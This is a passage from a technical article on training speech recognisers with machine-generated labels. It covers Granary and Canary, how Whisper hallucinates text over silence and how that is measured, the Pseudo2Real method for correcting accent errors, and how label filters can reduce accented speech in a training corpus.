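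Every model trained for 80,000 steps on about ten hours of audio per step, or about 800,000 hours in total, regardless of the size of its dataset. The English model with Granary's labels went through its data about 57 times, and the one with MOSEL's about 34 times. The experiment therefore shows that Granary's labels are as useful as MOSEL's with fewer distinct recordings, but not that they reduce the amount of training needed.

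It is also unclear which part of the pipeline helped. Granary's transcripts came from a new Whisper run with speech detection and went through stricter filters and Qwen. Koluguri and colleagues did not test these changes separately. For Croatian, they drew a random sample from Granary to match MOSEL's smaller selection, so the two models may not have been trained on the same recordings.

Another limitation is that Whisper large-v3 labelled both corpora. If it always mistranscribes a certain name or accent, both sets of labels contain the error, and comparing them cannot show how much it harms a model trained on them. The experiment measures how much better Granary is than an earlier set of Whisper labels, but it does not compare Granary with human transcripts. A small direct test would be possible with VoxPopuli, which also has 1,791 hours of transcribed speech in 16 languages, including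 English and Croatian. The pipeline could label the same recordings, and one model could then be trained on the human transcripts and another on the pipeline's labels.

### Canary and Parakeet

NVIDIA released Granary together with two recognisers trained on it: Canary-1B-v2, which also translates, and the smaller Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes 1.7 million hours of training data for Canary. Granary supplied 997,000 of these hours, counting a recording once for its transcript and again for its translation. Another 478,000 hours are English recordings from Granary that a language model translated into the other 24 languages.

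The remaining 227,000 hours, or 13%, come from a collection that Sekoyan and colleagues describe as human-labelled. Some 197,000 of those hours are English speech with translations into other languages, probably around 9,000 hours of recordings counted once for each target language. The 13% therefore overstates the human share for speech recognition. Only 20,000 of the 658,000 hours used to train Canary and Parakeet to transcribe, or 3%, have human labels.

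VoxPopuli makes up more than 95% of the transcription data for most languages other than the largest. Sekoyan and colleagues consider this a weakness, because parliamentary speech is unlike everyday conversation. Without VoxPopuli, they would have lost 15 of the 25 languages.

In a final stage of training, they tried to correct the imbalance by giving increasing weight to better data, including human transcripts and Granary's YouTube recordings. They kept translations only if their quality score was above 0.85, though this filter cannot remove misheard words. They also added 36,000 hours of audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts, in case the models had inherited Whisper's hallucinations.

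Canary is more accurate than Whisper on average, even though Whisper generated most of its training labels. Its average WER over 24 languages and three test collections was 8.1%, against 9.9% for Whisper large-v3 and 9.7% for Parakeet. The table shows some of the FLEURS results and the hours of transcription data in each language.

| Language | Granary hours | Human-labelled hours | Whisper large-v3 | Canary-1B-v2 |
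|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 4,010 | 14 | 68.9% | 18.3% |
| Greek | 11,009 | 25 | 27.0% | 9.2% |
| Lithuanian | 10,775 | 20 | 22.3% | 12.4% |
| Polish | 17,203 | 316 | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Russian | 20,460 | 1,716 | 4.2% | 6.9% |

Canary improved on Whisper most in the languages where Whisper was weakest, and did worse than Whisper in Polish and Russian. Whisper's errors in Maltese probably vary a good deal from one recording to the next. If so, the counting argument would explain some of this pattern. Whisper makes few errors in Russian, which leaves less room for improvement.

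The human-labelled data may explain much of the rest. It includes recordings from FLEURS, and the last stage of training gave these more and more weight. That stage lowered Canary's average WER on FLEURS from 11.0% to 8.4%, but raised it from 8.3% to 8.9% on another collection, CoVoST2. Some of the gain on FLEURS therefore probably comes from training on similar recordings. These averages don't show which errors remain, so finding out whether Canary repeats particular mistakes of Whisper's would require comparing the two models' wrong words on the same recordings.

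Later research has also used Granary's labels. *Discrete Diffusion for Generative Modeling of Text-Aligned Speech Tokens* (2025) used Granary's 275,000 hours of English to train a model that reconstructs speech from a compressed form. *Which Data Matter?* (2026) used the English part to study how to select training data, and acknowledged that the pseudo-labels may contain some noise.

In *MOSELv2*, a discussion mgaido91 opened on the dataset's page, MOSEL's maintainers say that Granary's texts have in turn replaced the original transcripts in every subset, though the old version is still available as v1.1. A developer who downloads the current version as a baseline for Granary would be comparing Granary's labels largely with themselves.

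## Whisper's invented sentences and the models trained on its output

Whisper often writes text when nobody is speaking, so Granary uses lists of stock phrases to filter it out. This makes the corpus cleaner, but it doesn't teach a student model to write nothing when there is no speech. The student may therefore hallucinate over silence even if none of its training labels contains a hallucination.

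### Why Whisper writes over silence

When speech is clear, the sound largely determines the next word Whisper's decoder writes. In noise or silence, the prediction depends mostly on which texts accompanied similar audio in training and which words usually follow one another.

Some of those texts probably had nothing to do with the sound. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that nobody curated Whisper's training data by hand, so silence, noise or music could be paired with arbitrary text. This is likely at the end of an online video, where a farewell or a subtitle credit may stay on the screen while only music plays. Mismatched labels are a familiar cause of hallucination, and Frieske and Shi (2024) used them deliberately in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*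 to build recognisers prone to it.

Whisper's output fits this explanation. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us* includes transcripts of a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast. For much of the last 20 minutes, the first large version of Whisper repeats a sentence asking viewers to subscribe to a channel. The much later large-v3 also ends its transcript by thanking viewers for watching the video. The broadcast presumably contains speech, but Whisper is so poor at Amharic that the speech may have guided the decoder little better than noise would.

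A phrase can be a model's most probable output even if it is usually wrong. Suppose the training data includes 100 clips of closing music that the model cannot distinguish. Thirty are labeled "thanks for watching", 25 have an empty label, and the other 45 each have a different text. The most probable output for these clips is "thanks for watching", although 70 of them have some other label.

Whisper has a safeguard against such output, which uses two numbers. One is the probability of a special token that means "no speech". The other is the average log-probability of the tokens in the transcript. By default, Whisper discards a segment only if the first number is above 0.6 and the second is below −1.0. In the example, suppose "thanks" has a probability of 0.30, but "for", "watching" and the end of the transcript then follow with probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.95. The average log-probability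 is

(log 0.30 + log 0.95 + log 0.98 + log 0.95) / 4 = −0.33

This is well above −1.0, so Whisper keeps the sentence. A stock phrase passes the confidence check because its later words are easy to predict from the first one.

A recogniser that relies less on its earlier words should have less of this problem. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran two models on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of street noises, engines and similar sounds. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and a model using CTC did so for 13.5%. The models also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the decoder.

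### How often it happens

The best-known early measurement is *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech that includes speakers with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Whisper hallucinated more for speakers with aphasia, especially when the recordings had long stretches in which nobody spoke.

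Whisper hallucinates much more often on audio with no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected 301,317 such files and found that large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them. Two outputs, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up 35% of the hallucinations. Rarer ones included a credit to the subtitling community Amara and the sentence "I'm not sure what I'm doing here".

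Whether Whisper invents text depends on the length of a clip as well as its sound. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the files, Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often produced a different phrase at a different length. The researchers also added other sounds before or after 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. With 30-second additions, 45% of the transcripts contained repeated text or a listed phrase, compared with none of the originals. This is consistent with the higher rates for speakers who pause for a long time.

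For *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, published in September 2026, Husein Zolkepli of the Malaysian company Scicom tested Whisper large-v3 on three kinds of audio without speech. The model produced words for 61.9% of the silent clips, 97.0% of the music clips and 89.9% of the clips with other sounds. All three rates rise to 100% if a lone full stop also counts as a hallucination. The 61.9% figure is imprecise because there were only 42 silent clips, all of faint room noise. Some of the music clips may contain singing.

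Such differences in counting explain much of the variation between published rates. For large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, Wang and colleagues counted any output and got 99.97%. Aparin and colleagues counted only the clips that passed Whisper's two-part safeguard and got about 96%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) discarded every output with a no-speech probability above 0.6, regardless of the model's confidence in the text, and got 76%. Most outputs in Wang and colleagues' test were short, with more than half of the clips producing only the word "so" and 8.5% producing more than five tokens.

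### Finding words where nobody speaks

A corpus builder can look for hallucinated labels without a human transcript. If a voice activity detector finds no speech in a recording, any words in the label are probably hallucinations. Zolkepli used this test to search 8,000 clips from each of several collections and also counted transcripts in which Whisper repeated a token at least six times in a row.

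The search found hallucinations in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of sounds from YouTube. The rate was 0.41% for GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube recordings. It was 2.94% for a collection of meetings and 0.05% for the parliamentary speeches in VoxPopuli.

GigaSpeech's builders had cut the recordings to the parts where people speak, so few clips without a voice were left to trigger the fault. If s is the share of clips without speech and h is the share of those for which Whisper writes words, the search should find about

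s × h

of the clips, ignoring those that only contain repetition. With h at 90%, AudioSet's rate implies that 61% of its clips have no speech, and GigaSpeech's rate implies 0.5%. Whisper could therefore behave identically on the silent clips in both collections. A low rate in a corpus of cut speech is not evidence that the labelling model can stay silent.

The detector's errors limit this method. Wang and colleagues report that Silero, the detector used in this search and in Granary's pipeline, correctly classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, another collection of everyday sounds. When the detector mistakes a noise for a voice, the search misses any text Whisper produced for that noise. When it misses quiet speech, the search flags a correct transcript as a hallucination. Because the search checks whole clips, it also can't detect an invented sentence at the end of a clip that contains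 some real speech.

The other way to find hallucinations is to search for known phrases. Zolkepli merged four public sources, including Granary's phrase lists, into a lexicon of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. The lexicon is less useful than its size suggests, because only 3,882 of the 39,476 phrases that Zolkepli considered for further use had occurred more than once. Many of the rest were long fragments, such as a garbled sentence about a vehicle's mileage. On real clips without a voice, 54% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase in the lexicon, so a search for phrases alone would miss almost half. About a fifth of the outputs for clips with speech also matched.

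The most common hallucinated phrases are the hardest to remove safely, because people say them too. Barański and colleagues kept a phrase on their removal list only if it had occurred more than four times and a language model scored it as unusual in English. "Thanks for watching" met both conditions, but "thank you", which made up a quarter of all hallucinations, did not. A short list also works poorly on new sounds. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built one from ESC-50 and applied it to UrbanSound8K, the hallucination rate fell only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

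Combining the two methods works better than using either alone. Barański and colleagues tested them on speech with other sounds added before or after it. Whisper's unprocessed transcripts of this audio had a word error rate of 104.8%. Deleting repetitions and listed phrases reduced it to 17.1%. Using Silero to remove the parts without speech before transcription reduced it to 8.0%, and doing both reduced it to 6.5%.

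### Do students inherit the fault?

Zolkepli argues that filtering can improve a corpus and still leave the student model inventing text where there is no speech. Suppose Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over a piece of music. The filter detects the bad label and deletes the audio along with it. The student never learns that the correct transcript of that music is empty. Speech corpora contain few silent clips, so the student has almost no examples of when to write nothing. According to Zolkepli, the student learns to handle speech well from Whisper but also inherits Whisper's habits on all other audio.

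The first part of the argument is convincing. Deleting the example prevents the student from learning the false sentence, but teaching it to output nothing would require keeping the audio with an empty label. The second part depends on how the student acquires Whisper's errors. Distil-Whisper's students began as partial copies of Whisper, so they could inherit the fault through their parameters, whatever their labels contained. Canary and Parakeet, the recognisers trained on Granary, have a different design and did not start from Whisper. If the filters had removed every hallucinated label, these models would have no obvious source for Whisper's stock phrases, though they might output other text, or none, when given music.

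NVIDIA also put some of the missing examples back. Sekoyan and colleagues added non-speech audio with empty labels to Canary's training data, using material that Granary's filters had rejected. This audio made up about 2% of the total. Canary is therefore a poor example of a student model that never learned to output nothing when there is no speech, although Zolkepli acknowledges the added audio and criticises this remedy separately.

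The paper's main tables cover three OpenAI models and two Malaysian versions of Whisper, but none of the student models that it says inherited the fault. The closest substitute is Whisper large-v3-turbo, which has a much smaller decoder. It wrote words for 59.5% of the silent clips, 96.7% of the music and 80.7% of the other sounds, so a smaller decoder alone evidently doesn't fix the problem. But OpenAI did not make turbo by training on filtered transcripts from large-v3, so turbo's results don't test the argument about filtering.

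Distil-Whisper's developers found that it inserted fewer words in long recordings than its teacher, Whisper, the opposite of what one would expect if the student simply inherited its teacher's errors. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two models on 13 sets of recordings, using up to 1,000 examples from each. The language model GPT-4o mini checked each transcript against the reference and judged whether it contained a hallucination. The table shows the seven sets with the largest differences.

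| Recordings | Whisper large-v2 | Its distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| Conversational speech | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Speech in the home | 17.9% | 16.0% |
| Medical consultations | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| US Supreme Court hearings | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| Air traffic control | 19.6% | 29.6% |
| Speech altered to mislead recognisers | 57.6% | 64.3% |

On the other six sets, the rates differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The student hallucinated less on six sets, more on six and equally often on one. Its training data included meetings, which may explain part of its advantage on meeting recordings. Air traffic control is very unlike the speech it learned from. The judgements are somewhat uncertain, since GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator in 60% of cases and two human annotators agreed with each other in 71%.

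These results show that the student still hallucinates on speech, about as often as its teacher overall, but the argument concerns what it outputs over silence or music, which they don't cover. A direct test would run Distil-Whisper, Parakeet and Canary on the same silent, musical and other clips as Whisper, and compare the invented phrases as well as the hallucination rates. If Canary produced "thanks for watching" over music, its training labels would be the likely source, because it does not share Whisper's parameters.

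A high rate of invented text would not prove that a model inherited the fault from Whisper, since other recognisers have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognising whispered speech, reports results on noise recordings that should produce no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. These rates can't be compared with Whisper's because the recordings were different. Any decoder that predicts text from earlier text may develop this fault if it rarely trains on silence, whether or not Whisper produced its labels.

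### Training on audio without speech

Training a model on noise and music with empty labels can reduce hallucinations, but it can also teach the model to leave out real speech. Wang and colleagues trained Whisper's whole decoder on 105 hours of such audio and nothing else. Its hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell to 0.01%, but its word error rate on audiobooks rose to 100%, because an empty transcript had been the correct output for every training example.

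Training a much smaller part of the model avoided this. In each layer of large-v3's decoder, 20 attention heads determine which earlier parts of the text matter for the next token. Wang and colleagues switched them off one at a time and found that three contributed most to the hallucinations. Training only these three on the same audio reduced the hallucination rate to 15.5%, while the WER on the clearer audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. Training on non-speech audio alone can therefore reduce hallucinations without ruining transcription, at least for audiobooks. The test doesn't show whether the model still transcribes a short "thank you" after a long pause.

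Besides the clips without speech, Zolkepli's benchmark includes 6,267 clips in 83 languages in which a synthetic voice says a phrase from the lexicon. For these clips, writing the phrase is correct. The Malaysian models in the table are versions of Whisper that the company Mesolitica trained further on Malay and other speech, along with non-speech audio.

| Model | Words on silence | Words on music | Words on other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
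|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malaysian large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malaysian turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

The Malaysian turbo model writes the least text on noise, but it recovers far fewer of the spoken phrases than OpenAI's models do. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase occurs several times in a row. Zolkepli concludes that it learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence. Its specialisation in Malay could also explain the missed phrases. On FLEURS its character error rate (CER) in a typical language is 126%, against 7.5% for large-v3, and a model that inaccurate in other languages would miss most of the spoken phrases even without a general tendency to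 write less.

A controlled experiment by Zolkepli gives better evidence. Zolkepli trained large-v3 further with 33 combinations of settings, twice each. One version of the training data had 36,183 clips, 77% of them with empty labels. The second version added 22,845 clips of synthetic voices saying phrases from the lexicon, labelled with those phrases. A model trained on the second version had to learn that "thank you for watching" is wrong over music but right when somebody says it.

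In 31 of the 33 pairs, training with the spoken phrases reduced the share of real voice-free clips for which the model wrote words. In 32, it increased the share of spoken phrases the model recovered. The median changes were a fall of 11.8 percentage points in the first share and a rise of 18.6 points in the second. In all 30 pairs where both models had a WER of 4.0% or lower on audiobooks, the model trained with the phrases wrote words for fewer of the voice-free clips.

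Adding the phrases also lowered the share of empty labels from 77% to 47%. By the counting argument, this should have made the models write more text when given noise, but they generally wrote less. The balance of labels alone can't explain that improvement. The change in balance could explain some of the gain in recovered phrases. So could the similarity between the training and test clips, which came from the same lexicon and speech synthesisers. Zolkepli did not test whether an equal number of ordinary spoken sentences would have worked as well.

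The model that Zolkepli considers best produced words for 2.4% of the silent clips, or one in 42. The table compares it with large-v3 and the model trained with the same settings but without the spoken phrases.

| Measure | Large-v3 | Best model | Same settings, no spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on real voice-free clips | 99.9% | 47.8% | 15.0% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% | 51.1% |
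| WER on audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Average CER in 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% | 68.0% |

This was one of the two pairs in which adding the spoken phrases made the model write more over voice-free audio. They were still worth adding, because the model trained without them missed almost half of the phrases that were actually spoken. The best model is also less accurate than large-v3 in English and on the multilingual test, and it still writes words for almost half of the voice-free clips. Zolkepli chose these clips because large-v3 failed on them, which partly explains the 99.9% and makes the fall to 47.8% look larger than it would on randomly chosen noise. This selection matters less for the comparison between paired models.

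Two methods from 2026 change Whisper's internal representations while it runs, without retraining it. Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks the encoder's output into separate features, and shifted the ten features most linked to hallucination. Their strongest version reduced large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% on 26,963 clips, but it raised the CER for Chinese on FLEURS from 9.3% to 59.9%, perhaps because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed the part of the decoder's internal state that distinguishes noises that trigger text from noises that do not. When they did this only for clips that Whisper flagged as possibly silent, the average hallucination rate across three collections fell from 47.2% to 4.1%. However, the WER on the clearer audiobooks rose from 4.1% to 6.2%, and the system discarded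 2.9% of those recordings as silence. In the same tests, WhisperX, which runs a separate voice activity detector before Whisper, had a hallucination rate of 5.2% and a WER of 2.7%, and it discarded none of the speech.

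## Pseudo2Real: when the labelling model mishears an accent

In a recording of accented English, a speaker says "Emmanuel Opuru said the suspects will face murder charge". The teacher model that labels the recording writes "the man on the opposite side of the suspect with face, mother, child". A student model trained on such labels then transcribes "an audience member said later" in a new recording as "audience will be a side later". *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an accent error that passed from teacher to student, and proposes a way to undo such errors without human transcripts of the accent.

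The word "survived" is a clearer example. In a training recording, the teacher transcribed "has survived" as "as a vif". Before training on the pseudo-labels, the student correctly transcribed "if the child survives" in a test recording, but afterwards it wrote "if the child is a vice". The pseudo-labels introduced this error, although they improved other words in the same sentence.

In another example, the student ends a sentence with the words "full stop", as its teacher had done. Lin and colleagues call this a hallucination, but the speaker in the training recording may have read the punctuation aloud, in which case the teacher was right. They did not count how often the student repeated its teacher's errors, so these examples show only that a student can repeat them.

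### Ten African accents

The recordings come from AfriSpeech-200, a corpus of 200 hours of English from speakers with 120 African accents. Lin and colleagues chose ten accents with many recordings, named after the speakers' native languages, and split them into one group of Igbo, Swahili, Hausa, Zulu and Twi and another of Yoruba, Ijaw, Afrikaans, Idoma and Setswana. One group was the source, with human transcripts, and the other was the target, for which the student had only audio and pseudo-labels. The researchers then swapped the groups' roles and averaged the results.

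In the main experiment, the teacher and student models were the same size, either Whisper tiny (39 million parameters) or Whisper small (244 million). The table gives the average word error rate (WER) on the target accents.

| Training | Whisper tiny | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Whisper's own | 106.5% | 54.9% |
| Human transcripts of the source accents | 88.2% | 48.6% |
| Pseudo-labels of the target accents | 89.3% | 47.2% |
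| Pseudo-labels with a confidence filter | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Pseudo-labels with text correction | 83.8% | 55.6% |
| Pseudo-labels with Pseudo2Real | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Human transcripts of the target accents | 62.6% | 41.0% |

Lin and colleagues describe the usual teacher as a model trained on the source accents. If they used that teacher here, the second row gives its results, and the student copied it closely. With Whisper small, the WERs in the second and third rows differ by at most 0.4 points for nine of the ten accents.

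The last row, training on human transcripts, is meant as an upper bound on performance. For Whisper small, human transcripts lowered the WER by 6.2 points compared with pseudo-labels, and Pseudo2Real lowered it by 2.2. For Whisper tiny, Pseudo2Real did better than the upper bound because the model trained on human transcripts had a WER of 88.0% on the Twi accent and 112.4% on Idoma. That model inserted 670 words across 58 Twi recordings, compared with 262 for Pseudo2Real. Across the other eight accents, the model trained on human transcripts had a lower WER than Pseudo2Real, 53.2% against 58.9%.

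### Subtracting the effect of machine labels

Pseudo2Real changes the student's parameters and leaves the labels alone. Lin and colleagues train two copies of the same model on the source recordings, one with human transcripts and one with pseudo-labels. If θ stands for all of a model's parameters, the correction τ is the difference between the copies:

τ = θ(source, human) − θ(source, pseudo)

They then train a third copy on pseudo-labels of the target accents and add a scaled version of the correction:

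θ(corrected) = θ(target, pseudo) + λ × τ

The first two copies share a starting point and learn from the same audio, so much of what they learn about the voices and recording conditions should cancel out in the subtraction, leaving mostly the effect of the labels. Suppose one parameter is 1.30 in the copy trained on human transcripts and 1.10 in the copy trained on pseudo-labels. The correction is 0.20, so with λ at 0.3, a value of 0.90 in the target student becomes 0.96. Adding differences like this can work because models that start from the same parameters tend to stay close during further training.

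Lin and colleagues choose λ using held-out source recordings, so they still need no transcripts of the target accents. In their tests, the best values were about 0.2 to 0.3, and larger values raised the WER sharply.

Much of the improvement for Whisper tiny probably came from stopping the model from adding words nobody said. On the Hausa, Yoruba, Ijaw and Idoma accents, the uncorrected student had WERs between 112% and 158%, so it must have inserted many words. These four account for about four fifths of the total gain. Whisper small's WER never exceeded 67% with plain pseudo-labels, and it gained far less.

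The confidence filter kept only pseudo-labels to which the teacher gave a high enough average probability per word. It can't correct labels, so if the teacher confidently writes "side", the wrong label stays, and if the teacher is unsure, the filter drops the recording from the student's training data. The filter lowered Whisper tiny's WER by 0.6 points but raised Whisper small's by 1.6, mainly because Whisper small's WER on Hausa rose from 58.2% to 78.3%.

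The text correction used T5, a language model that learned to turn the teacher's output for the source accents into the human transcripts, then rewrote the target labels. Unlike the corrector in *ReHear*, T5 had no access to the audio, so it could restore "said" only if the rest of the sentence suggested that word. Text correction helped Whisper tiny on average, but it raised Whisper small's WER on the Ijaw accent from 52.4% to 137.0%. On the other nine accents, Whisper small's WER was almost the same with text correction (46.6%) as without it (46.7%).

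### When a correction fails on another accent

A correction learned on one accent helps with another only if the teacher makes similar mistakes on both. Suppose the teacher transcribes the source group's pronunciation of "said" as "side". The correction moves the student towards writing "said" for that sound. If people with the target accent use the same sound when they say "side", the correction will turn right words into wrong ones. A correction for errors caused by a particular microphone or room might also fail on other recordings. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be weak or harmful in such cases.

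Hausa seems to be one of them. Pseudo2Real raised Whisper small's WER in Hausa from 58.2% to 78.0%. Training on human transcripts of the source accents had also raised Hausa's WER, from 60.6% to 73.8%, which suggests that something about those five accents or their recordings transferred poorly to Hausa. Language family is a poor guide to which accents will get worse. Hausa is the only Afro-Asiatic language of the ten, but Afrikaans is the only Indo-European one, and its WER fell from 36.4% to 32.4%.

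A variant of the method avoided the increase in errors that a single correction caused for Hausa. Lin and colleagues sorted the source speakers into eight groups by the sound of their voices, calculated a correction for each group and averaged the eight. They tested this on the first five accents, with Whisper large as the teacher and Whisper small as the student. The WER for Hausa was 55.0% without a correction, 65.3% with a single correction and 53.9% with the average of eight. Over all five accents, the figures were 45.0%, 45.4% and 41.9%. The benefit is less clear with Whisper medium as the teacher. The variant's result was 40.5%, but the paper gives two different averages for the single correction, 40.5% and 43.1%. The test sets are also small, with 54 recordings for Afrikaans, so differences of a point or two mean little.

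### How much a student copies

Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, measured how often a student model copies the kind of label errors that Lin and colleagues illustrated. They trained a recogniser on 54 hours of English banking calls, with pseudo-labels from four sizes of Whisper. The student reproduced nearly 100% of the wrong words in its labels, though part of this may be memorisation, since it had presumably trained on those same recordings. Bad labels also did harm on new calls, where each extra point of WER in the labels added 1.31 points to the student's WER. The student's WER on these calls was 17.2% with the best Whisper labels and 32.1% with the worst, compared with 10.3% with human transcripts.

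Kumar and colleagues then used the same pseudo-labels in a different way. The student writes four transcripts of each recording, and each transcript i receives the reward

rᵢ = 1 − WER(transcript i, pseudo-label)

Training makes a transcript more likely if its reward is above the average of the four, and less likely if it is below. Suppose the pseudo-label has "side" where the speaker said "said". If all four transcripts contain "said", they all lose the same amount of reward, so the average drops by that amount too and the error has no effect. The student can learn "side" only if at least one of its own transcripts contains it.

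This method gave a WER of 12.2% with the best Whisper labels and 14.1% with the worst. The student still copied 68% of the wrong words in labels with a single error, but only 27% in labels with eleven or more.

The method may work less well for accents. It depends on the teacher and student making different mistakes. Before this training, the student wrote the teacher's wrong word in only 10% to 30% of its attempts. If both models make the same mistake on an accent, the wrong word will appear in far more of the attempts and training will reinforce it. Kumar and colleagues did not report results by accent.

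### How filters can add bias

Recognisers are still much less accurate for some accents than for others. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings, comparing a standard accent in each set with the accent with the highest WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham found that the relative disadvantage of second-language speakers grew as models got larger and better at native speech.

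If a teacher has this weakness, a filter with one threshold for everyone will discard a larger share of some groups' speech. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 recordings of ten words each, 9,000 in a common accent and 1,000 in a rare one. The teacher gets each word wrong independently, with a probability of 10% for the common accent and 30% for the rare one. An example in NVIDIA's documentation for its data-curation software keeps recordings with a WER of up to 30%, which here means at most three wrong words. Distil-Whisper's threshold of 10% allows one.

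| Filter | Common accent | Rare accent | Rare accent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| WER up to 30% | 8,885 | 650 | 6.8% |
| WER up to 10% | 6,625 | 149 | 2.2% |

The stricter filter removes 26% of the recordings in the common accent and 85% of those in the rare one. As with Witbrock and Hauptmann's caption filter, the recordings that remain are those the recogniser already handles well. Errors in real corpora cluster in difficult recordings, so the percentages would differ, but the accent with more errors would normally still lose more of its recordings.

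A confidence threshold should have a similar effect. *Toward fairness in speech recognition* uses a recogniser's average confidence as a stand-in for accuracy when looking for groups of speakers whose speech it transcribes poorly. This works only if confidence tends to be lower for those groups, and if it is, a confidence filter would discard a larger share of their speech. The pipeline in *Conformer-1* (2024) removes segments with an average word confidence below 0.8.

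The same pipeline drops recordings with more than five seconds of continuous silence. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, point out that systems' assumptions about pauses fit typical adult conversation but fail for people who pause mid-sentence. A silence rule could therefore exclude many speakers with aphasia, for whom Whisper also hallucinates more.

No published study appears to have counted how much speech of each accent a pseudo-label filter removes. Granary's figures on retained hours are by language, not accent. The nearest evidence concerns the language checks used in building Whisper, OWSM v4 and Granary. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, found that language-identification models often label accented speech as the speaker's native language or a related one. They present evidence that the models rely on short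 sound patterns, which reveal the accent more than the language.

Such a check could remove a great deal of accented speech. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, ran one of Meta's language-identification models on three collections of English from non-native speakers. It recognised 93% of the clips as English in one collection, 57% in another and only 14% in Svarah, a collection of Indian English. A filter that used this model to select English would discard 86% of the Svarah clips, however good their transcripts were. Other language-identification models may do better, so we cannot infer from this figure how much Whisper's check removed from Granary.

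Kim and colleagues also found a simple remedy. Using only native speech, they identified the direction in the model's internal representation that separates English from the speakers' first languages, then removed that component before the model identified the language. Across five versions of the model, this raised the share of Svarah clips recognised as English by 51 to 71 percentage points and hardly changed the results for native speech.

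Filtering less is an alternative if the labels are good enough. In *StreamHear* (2026), a student trained on all the pseudo-labels for a set of company earnings calls had a WER of 6.63%, compared with 6.92% when trained on only the most confident quarter. But its developers had adapted the teacher to such calls, and a teacher that gets a third of the words wrong in an accent would produce much worse labels. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) recommends keeping recordings that are hard but correctly labelled, and warns that excessive filtering can erase dialects and switches between languages. However, it is difficult to tell a hard recording from a bad label without a human transcript.

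Checking transcripts against the audio helps with this. Lei, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* that text-only filters prefer fluent sentences even when they don't match what an accented speaker said. They generated up to 28 transcripts of each Indian English recording by slightly altering the model or the sound. They then selected transcripts using SONAR's comparison of speech and text, along with a predicted WER. Training on about 1,500 selected recordings gave a WER of 10.91%, close to the 10.45% from 30,000 recordings with human transcripts. An earlier selection step used the untranscribed test audio, so the WER may be higher for new speakers.

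Pseudo-labels can also widen the gap between groups even when nothing filters them. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021), which covers learning from partly labelled data in general, explains that groups with high initial accuracy get better pseudo-labels, so they improve more. The AfriSpeech results loosely fit this pattern. Plain pseudo-labels lowered Whisper small's WER by an average of 8.9 points on the five accents it had handled best and by 6.5 points on the other five.

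Researchers often can't check for such differences because corpora lack information about the speakers. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) notes that Common Voice collected no information on race or ethnicity and did not offer African American English as an accent option. In *Pashto Common Voice* (2026), 98% of speakers had not reported their gender. AfriSpeech-200 does have accent labels and human transcripts, so a developer could run an existing filter on it and count the recordings that remain for each accent.

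### Errors in human-labelled data

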